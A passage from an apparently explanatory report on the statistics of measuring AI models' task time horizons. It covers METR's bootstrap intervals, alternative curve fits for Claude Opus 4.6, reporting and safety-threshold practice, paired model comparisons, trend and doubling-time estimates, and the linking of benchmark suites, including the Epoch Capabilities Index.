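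METR found this pattern when it raised C to 100,000, a value at which the penalty has no practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The penalty had also lowered the 80% horizons for all models.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR's bootstrap, introduced earlier, is hierarchical. Each resample imitates drawing a new suite and takes four steps:

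1. Draw as many families as the suite has, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw its tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw the model's runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, so their intervals leave out the 250 lowest and 250 highest horizons. Drawing from all 228 tasks individually would count similar tasks as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

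The bootstrap becomes unstable when few families contain failures on long tasks. With 80 families, a resample omits any given family 37% of the time. The table gives the chance that a resample omits every family in which the model failed a long task.

| Families with failures on long tasks | Chance that a resample omits all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

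The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of resamples exceed. If three or fewer task families contain failures on long tasks, more than 2.5% of resamples will include none of those failures. In those resamples, only failures on shorter tasks pull the fitted curve down, so it may cross 50% far beyond the longest task. Fixing a faulty scoring rule in one family could reduce the number of families with failures on long tasks from four to three and greatly raise the upper end.

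The interval is lopsided because the formula for ln h divides by the slope. In the earlier example of 50 tasks between 1 and 16 hours, the true horizon is 16 hours and the slope is 0.6. If the success rate at the centre stays the same, a slope of 0.9 gives a horizon of 11 hours and a slope of 0.3 gives 52 hours. By the normal approximation, about 4% of repeated measurements on such a suite would give a slope of zero or less, and so no meaningful horizon. If the program discards such resamples, the interval's upper end will look finite when it isn't. The evaluator should count them as unbounded and report how many there were.

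METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under two hours to more than 20, was lopsided in this way. One reader pointed out that the model had solved only about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours but about half of those that take four to 16. A curve that must fall as tasks get longer fits such results poorly, and many resamples will produce a very flat curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited test data. The larger suite later lowered the upper end to about 12 hours, which supports that view. But until METR had run the longer tasks, nobody could use that view to rule out a horizon of 20 hours.

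### Intervals for small samples

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the central-limit-theorem interval, nominally 95%, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

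Two alternatives did better. The Wilson interval contains every candidate success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate. The Bayesian interval comes from a prior in which all success rates are equally likely, updated with the results. The table compares the methods on 20 independent tasks.

| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
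|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28–72% | 30–70% | 30–70% | 30–70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 85–100% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

The methods agree when the model solves half the tasks and disagree near a perfect score, where a frontier model's results are likely to be. If the model solves all 20 of 20 tasks, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width, because neither allows for unobserved failures. Bootstrap intervals for time horizons have the same weakness, since if a model never fails a long task, no resample will contain such a failure.

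The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal approximation's. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also performed well. For questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage at every sample size. The usual standard-error correction for grouped questions, which Miller recommends, failed on small samples.

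### Profile likelihood and Bayesian intervals

A profile likelihood interval for a time horizon needs no resampling. For each candidate horizon, the evaluator finds the slope that makes the results most probable and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every horizon whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest value. (The number is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

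In the 50-task example, when the results match the true curve exactly, the best-fitting slope shrinks towards zero as the candidate horizon increases. The curve approaches a flat line at the model's average success rate of 68%. The log-likelihood of that flat line is only 1.73 below the maximum, so the interval has no upper limit. Its lower limit is 5.7 hours. Fieller's method gave the same interval.

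This interval is more informative than a very large finite number because it shows that the suite cannot set an upper limit. But the calculation assumes that tasks are independent, so for a suite with task families, the evaluator needs a likelihood that includes the correlations between tasks in the same family, such as the one in Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model.

Bayesian intervals can always be finite because they combine the results with a prior. When the results provide little information about the slope, the interval's width depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the evaluator expects a slope of 0.6, based on other models, and expresses the uncertainty in that slope as a standard deviation. The table applies the earlier variance formula to the 50-task suite, adding the prior's information about the slope to the information from the results.

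| Standard deviation of the prior for the slope | Share of information about the slope from the prior | 95% interval for the horizon, each way |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0% | Factor of 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 55% | Factor of 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 92% | Factor of 3.0 |
| Slope known exactly | 100% | Factor of 2.8 |

An evaluator who gives the slope a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 has mostly assumed the slope. If the prior were centred on 0.9 while the true slope was 0.6, the estimated horizon would be about 11 hours instead of 16. A prior on the horizon also matters, because the results are only 5.7 times as probable under the best curve as under the flat line, which is little evidence against very long horizons. The interval's upper limit therefore depends mainly on how likely the evaluator considered such horizons beforehand.

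Other assumptions in a Bayesian model can matter even more. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's Bayesian reanalysis gave a recent model an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that another Bayesian model, fitted to the earlier suite, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference arose because Moss's analysis treated timed and estimated task lengths alike, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation in difficulty. A report of a Bayesian interval should therefore state the prior and the model, and show how the interval changes under a wider prior.

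### Taking the Opus 4.6 estimate apart

In its March note, METR refitted the results for Opus 4.6 with 11 other methods. Some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, some gave surprising results less influence, and some, such as a rolling average of success rates, used no formula. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. For recent models in general, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

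The table shows four of the fits, with and without the 34 public tasks. The values are approximate because they are worked back from METR's noise-corrected estimates and the percentage changes it reports.

| Fit | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's published method) | 12.0 h | 7.2 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 7.0 h | 1 h 17 min |
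| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 h | 7.5 h | 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 h | 5.8 h | 1 h 36 min |

The published figure of 12 hours is the highest of the eight 50% estimates. Removing the public tasks has a larger effect than changing the curve, and almost all of that effect comes from five research problems, as the earlier check showed. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

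All eight estimates lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the interval's lower end may still be too high. Correcting the private-task estimates for errors in task length lowers them to between 5.1 and 5.6 hours, before accounting for chance in which tasks are in the suite. Counting failed human attempts would raise the estimates. The interval covers only the uncertainty that resampling can reproduce, and these other choices add more uncertainty.

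Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The next table shows why, using slopes of about 0.6 for the real results and 0.92 for the altered ones.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
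| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves cross at about five hours. The steeper curve is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The model's results on long tasks are the same in both cases.

A few failures on easy tasks have a large effect because the log-likelihood heavily penalises results that the curve predicts are very unlikely. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69. If the predicted rate is 99.9%, a failure lowers it by ln 1,000, or 6.9, ten times as much. Flattening the curve reduces that penalty. Many other results constrain the curve in the middle of the range, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to limit how slowly it falls at the far end. For this reason,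 the change substantially affected the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the suite's upper limit.

A capability estimate should not fall when a model succeeds more often. An evaluator can test whether it does by changing the failures on easy tasks to successes and refitting. If the estimated horizon drops, the published figure depends partly on those failures. Holding the slope of the fitted curve constant prevents this, because every additional success then raises the estimate.

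### One slope for all models

METR tested how well each method predicted left-out task families. The logistic curve with one slope for all models came first on both squared error and log-likelihood, though several other methods were close.

METR arrived at this method by asking whether the slopes should be regularised towards their average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the penalty became stronger, and an unlimited penalty gives every model the same slope. Most of the apparent differences between models' slopes are therefore probably noise. The horizons in the earlier table imply a common slope of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for Opus 4.6 alone.

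Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the finding with 12 measures, and the common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of them. Some of these measures score the horizons directly. For a 50% horizon, the score counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones, so a lower score is better. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one. Separate slopes did better only on the score for 50% horizons with all tasks weighted equally. The evidence for a common slope is therefore strong for predicting success rates in general and slightly weaker for estimating the 50% horizon.

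These tests don't show that the same slope holds for the newest model on tasks longer than 30 hours, because they average over many models, most of them well inside the suite's range, and can only check predictions for tasks that exist. With a common slope, adding a new model can also slightly change the estimates for earlier ones, which METR's separate fits avoid. An evaluator should publish the estimates from both methods for a model near the ceiling, since a large gap between them shows that the horizon depends on the slope.

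### A reporting standard

A report should give readers enough information to judge whether the tasks support the capability estimate. The table lists what to include, with values for Opus 4.6 as of March 2026.

| Item | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | 50% time horizon of 12 h, 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 h |
| How the interval was made | Bootstrap over families, tasks and runs, which leaves out errors in task length and the choice of curve |
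| Tasks in the informative range | Of 19 software engineering tasks over 8 h, 10 had mixed results, 4 were reliably solved and 5 were never solved |
| Hardest task | No longer than 30 h, so the upper end of the interval is extrapolated |
| Share of task lengths measured by timing people | 71% of all tasks, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 h or more |
| Other curves | 8.4 h with a common slope, 11.2 h with a Weibull curve, 11.2 h with success capped at 99.5% |
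| Dependence on a few tasks | 7.2 h without the 34 public tasks |

A one-sentence version could read, "The 50% time horizon is probably at least 5 hours, with a best estimate of 8 to 12 hours and no reliable upper limit." It gives a range for the best estimate because reasonable fits give different values, and it omits the 66-hour figure because no task is close to that long.

Evaluators already publish parts of this. METR's March note has most of the rows for Opus 4.6, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. But readers often see only the estimate on a chart, so the chart should mark any interval that extends past the longest task.

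If a model is past the ceiling, the report should give a lower bound and no point estimate. Suppose a model solves 18 of 20 unrelated 16-hour tasks. The lower end of the Wilson interval for its success rate is 70%, so the report can say that the model's 50% time horizon on tasks of this kind is more than 16 hours, and that the suite cannot measure how much more. The same rule applies when a method fails to produce an estimate. METR listed no noise-corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 under one of its alternative methods, because some of the fitted curves never fell to 50%.

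Publishing a bound is also better than publishing nothing, because if evaluators published only precise estimates, the strongest models would be the most likely to be missing from the record. METR releases an estimate once it has one it is confident in, and warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. By May 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate, though METR attributes these gaps to limited capacity.

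### Threshold decisions without an upper limit

A safety policy may require stronger protections once a model's time horizon passes a threshold. A developer can use the lower end of the interval to show that a model has passed the threshold, but needs the upper end to show that it hasn't. If the interval has no upper limit, the measurement cannot show that the model is below any threshold, however high. The developer should then either apply the protections or collect separate evidence that the model is below the threshold, rather than rely on the point estimate, which may depend mostly on the slope.

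The interval for Opus 4.6 supports the conclusion that the model has passed a 4-hour threshold, but doesn't show whether it has passed a 40-hour one. The upper end of 66 hours appears to rule out a 100-hour horizon, but that assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the longest task.

A separate test of whether the model's horizon is below a threshold may need fewer tasks than a full measurement. For a 40-hour threshold, the evaluator could run the model on unrelated tasks of about 40 hours each. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task would fail five in a row about 3% of the time. Five failures out of five would therefore be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's 50% horizon is shorter than 40 hours, provided that longer tasks are harder on average. If the evaluator plans eight tasks from the start, seven failures and one success would also support that conclusion.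 Someone also has to confirm that each failed task can be passed.

This rule could impose burdensome protections on a harmless model just because the suite is too easy, which is a reason to build longer tasks. The problem is smaller when the threshold is far above the estimate. If the threshold were a year of human work, a developer could reasonably argue from other evidence that a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours is well below it. The safety report should then present that argument as a judgement and name the evidence for it, since the interval does not give an upper limit.

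## Comparing models and reading trends

Readers of a time-horizon chart mostly want to know whether one model is better than another and how fast the best models are improving. Both answers can be more certain than the estimate of any one model's time horizon, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike.

### Paired comparisons

In spring 2026, critics complained that METR's measurement failed to separate models that plainly differed. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlapped substantially, though the critics considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable. A METR researcher replied that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant. The researcher thought the fix was probably to present the uncertainty better.

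Overlap is a poor test even for independent estimates. Two estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. When both models attempt the same tasks, the estimates are not independent either:

variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 40 unrelated tasks once:

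| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 20 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 8 |

Model A solves 75% of the tasks (interval 62–88%) and model B solves 55% (interval 40–70%), so the intervals overlap. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the 20-point difference has an interval from just below 0 to 40 points.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator scores each task 1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0.2, but the variance is 12/40 − 0.2² = 0.26, so the standard error is √(0.26/40), or 0.081. The interval now runs from 4 to 36 points. An exact test gives a similar result. If the models were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of the 12 tasks on which their results differ, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur 3.9% of the time.

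Near a ceiling, two models may disagree on too few tasks for the exact test to detect a difference. A 5 to 0 split in favor of either model occurs by chance 6.25% of the time, so two models that disagree on five tasks or fewer can't differ significantly at the 5% level, however many tasks they both solve.

To compare two time horizons, the evaluator should draw the same families and tasks for both models in each bootstrap resample, refit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons. METR's published intervals don't allow this paired comparison because METR resamples each model separately, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In the January estimates, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the interval for that ratio would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. If their correlation were 0.9,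 it would run from 1.1 to 2.1. The difference is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.84. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can check whether it is.

METR used paired tests when it changed its evaluation software. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes (interval 49–171) with the old software and 78 minutes (interval 39–150) with the new. Although these intervals overlap, METR found that o3 scored significantly higher on the tasks with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, from 122 to 164 minutes, but METR reports significant differences only for o3 and GPT-4o.

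Pairing removes only the errors that the models share, so it does not remove the effect of a task type that suits one model unusually well, as the RE-Bench problems suit Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why a growth rate can be firmer than the levels

A steady doubling time means that the logarithm of the horizon rises along a straight line:

ln h = a + b × release date, with doubling time = (ln 2)/b

If every human time is too long by a factor k, every ln h is too high by ln k. This raises a and leaves b unchanged. For example, if all horizons are 2.3 times too long and the doubling time is 131 days, models reach any given horizon about 157 days later than the chart shows, but the growth rate is still correct.

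This is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed individual horizons a lot but hardly changed the doubling time. But an error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, the bias from more skilled people attempting the harder tasks.

The effect could be larger than any that ErnestScribbler measured. From the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, METR's time horizon estimates rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. Suppose the people who did the five-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the three-minute tasks. If people of constant skill had done all the tasks, the horizon would have doubled 7.5 times in the same period, and the doubling time would have been 114 days instead of 131.

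### How the trend changed in 2026

METR's January revision changed the doubling time much more than ErnestScribbler's variations did. The table gives the growth per year that each doubling time implies, and 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223), 3.6× a year | 197 days, 3.6× a year |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211), 4.6× a year | 131 days (107–161), 6.9× a year |
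| Since 2024 | 109 days, 10× a year | 89 days, 17× a year |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell while those for recent models rose. METR points out that the new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but the change is larger than this overlap suggests. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite.

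The near-identical figures for the period since 2019 are weaker evidence of stability than they look. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both trend lines start from the same old estimates for these models.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That is faster than the new suite's trend since 2023 but slower than its trend since 2024, so whether growth has sped up depends on the comparison period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, had also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

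### Acceleration and the newest models

A claim that progress has recently accelerated depends on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Suppose 11 models are released four months apart, their estimated horizons double every four months, and the newest model's interval is as wide, relative to its estimate, as Opus 4.6's. The table shows how the fitted doubling time changes if only the newest model's horizon is wrong.

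| Newest model's true horizon | Doubling time, all 11 models | Doubling time, last four models |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of its interval | 3.6 months | 2.3 months |
| As estimated | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Lower end of its interval | 4.2 months | 6.2 months |

The long-run trend hardly changes, but the recent trend could show either a sharp acceleration or a sharp slowdown. Some analysis errors also affect the newest models most. METR's March correction and the correction for noisy task lengths both lower the newest models' horizons more than those of earlier models, which flattens the end of the trend.

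In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested several growth curves on METR's data with a Bayesian model. Four shapes fitted about equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale (exponential growth), a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. Their forecasts differ widely (the table gives mean dates and 95% intervals).

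| Shape | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact.

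A METR researcher objected that results going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves with the earlier models included, and the four shapes still predicted about equally well. In METR's comparison, which used models up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbolic curve. That rules out some extreme shapes but not mild acceleration.

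Moss's 80% horizons, which are disputed, are much shorter than METR's, but using them would mostly shift the level of the trend. Moss later withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only tasks of typical difficulty. In Moss's forecasts, allowing for unusually hard tasks delays the date when models reach a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months with a straight-line trend and by 11 months with a quadratic one.

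### Linking an old suite to a new one

Psychometricians link two tests by including some of the same questions in both or by giving both to some of the same people. An evaluator can likewise link two task suites by keeping some tasks in both or running some models on both. METR's January revision shows that tasks need linking even when their times are in human hours, although an hour means the same in every suite.

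METR published old and new estimates for seven models. A straight line fitted to their logarithms gives, with horizons in minutes,

ln(new horizon) = 1.26 × ln(old horizon) − 1.06

The two suites give similar horizons at about one hour. The new suite tends to give shorter horizons below that and longer ones above it. Each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one, which is also the ratio of the two doubling times since 2023 (165/131). The apparent speed-up therefore comes almost entirely from the change of scale. Because the conversion between suites is based on only seven models, a single converted estimate has a 95% margin of about a factor of 2. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's old estimate of 122 minutes converts to about 148, within that margin of error.

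Errors build up when an evaluator links several suites in a row. If the shift in scale at each link has an independent margin of error of a factor of 1.2, the margin after four links is a factor of about 1.4. Errors in the multiplier, here 1.26, matter more because they change the growth rate. Two successive links that each overstate the multiplier by 10% overstate growth by 21%. The models used for linking also need to pass some tasks and fail others on both suites. Often only a few models qualify, because older models fail nearly all the new tasks and newer models pass nearly all the old ones.

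### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The fitting procedure finds all three from the table of scores.

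Suppose α is 1 and model P scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. P is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. Model Q has taken only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and 2 units above P. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same benchmark, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists as an advantage.

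Such links are weak when a score is near its ceiling. If P's score on the old benchmark rose from 97% to 98%, the estimates of the new benchmark's difficulty and Q's capability would both rise by 0.4 units. A one-point rise from 50% would raise them by only 0.04.

Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that the index has about 200 models, that a typical model has taken only a minority of the benchmarks, and that each benchmark counts as a single test question. School tests for different ages must also be linked across a wide range, and the choice of linking method can determine whether children's progress appears to speed up or slow down.

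The index also assumes that one number describes a model. If new benchmarks mostly test coding, a model especially good at coding will score higher on the index even if its other abilities have not improved. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models.

This matters for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three metrics, including the index and time horizons, but not on WeirdML. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics focus on programming and mathematics, and that WeirdML has too little early data for a strong test.

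Lewis suggests that the metrics may share a measurement error. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and METR's suite shifts from very short tasks to longer ones at about the point where progress seems to speed up. If the longer tasks have steeper slopes, steady progress would look like an acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis cannot test this because it uses one slope for all tasks. Lewis's explanation is plausible but unproven, and it would explain a single bend in the trend in 2024 but not the tenfold yearly growth of 2026.

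### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis's main objection, which applies to every capability scale, is that nothing guarantees that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. With temperature, by contrast, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. On the Epoch index, the logistic function sets the size of the steps. Other S-shaped functions can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently, so the data establish the order of the models much more firmly than the distances between them.

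Ratios between time horizons are meaningful only as ratios of time, not of capability. Lewis estimates horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis argues that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady growth in ability.

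Human hours are a partial answer because they mean something outside the test. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to eight, it can do tasks that would cost about eight times as much to hire someone for, however large the gain in ability was. The doubling time therefore describes growth in the length of the tasks. But a "two-hour task" could take one person an hour and another person four. Hours also don't measure how much harder a longer task is for AI, so an evaluator can't conclude from a doubled horizon that the model became twice as capable.

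### Time horizons and work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Extrapolating for the strongest model on 1 September gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

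Naam got the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, not from METR measurements. The conversion adds link error, and the result looks too high. METR's November estimate for the best public models was 27 hours at 50% success. With slopes between 0.6 and 0.8, that corresponds to about 3 to 5 hours at 80% success. Using that range instead of 26.7 hours reduces the gap to a factor of between 13 and 32.

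The human times may also differ, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, 12 minutes of staff time could correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. That could account for most of the remaining gap.

Internal work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. If 15% of requests failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, the model would need a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.8, these failures would make the 80% horizon almost six times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter, so a comparison at 50% would be more informative. Selection could bias the measured horizon upward if staff mostly give models tasks they expect the models to complete.

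Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to everyday research work, but the ratios of 33 to 177 do not measure an error in METR's estimates. Naam's claim about growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant ratio between the two scales would not affect the growth rate. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But these data cover only four months, and if staff gave the models harder tasks as the models improved, measured growth would understate the growth in capability. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to test successive models on a fixed sample of its internal tasks.
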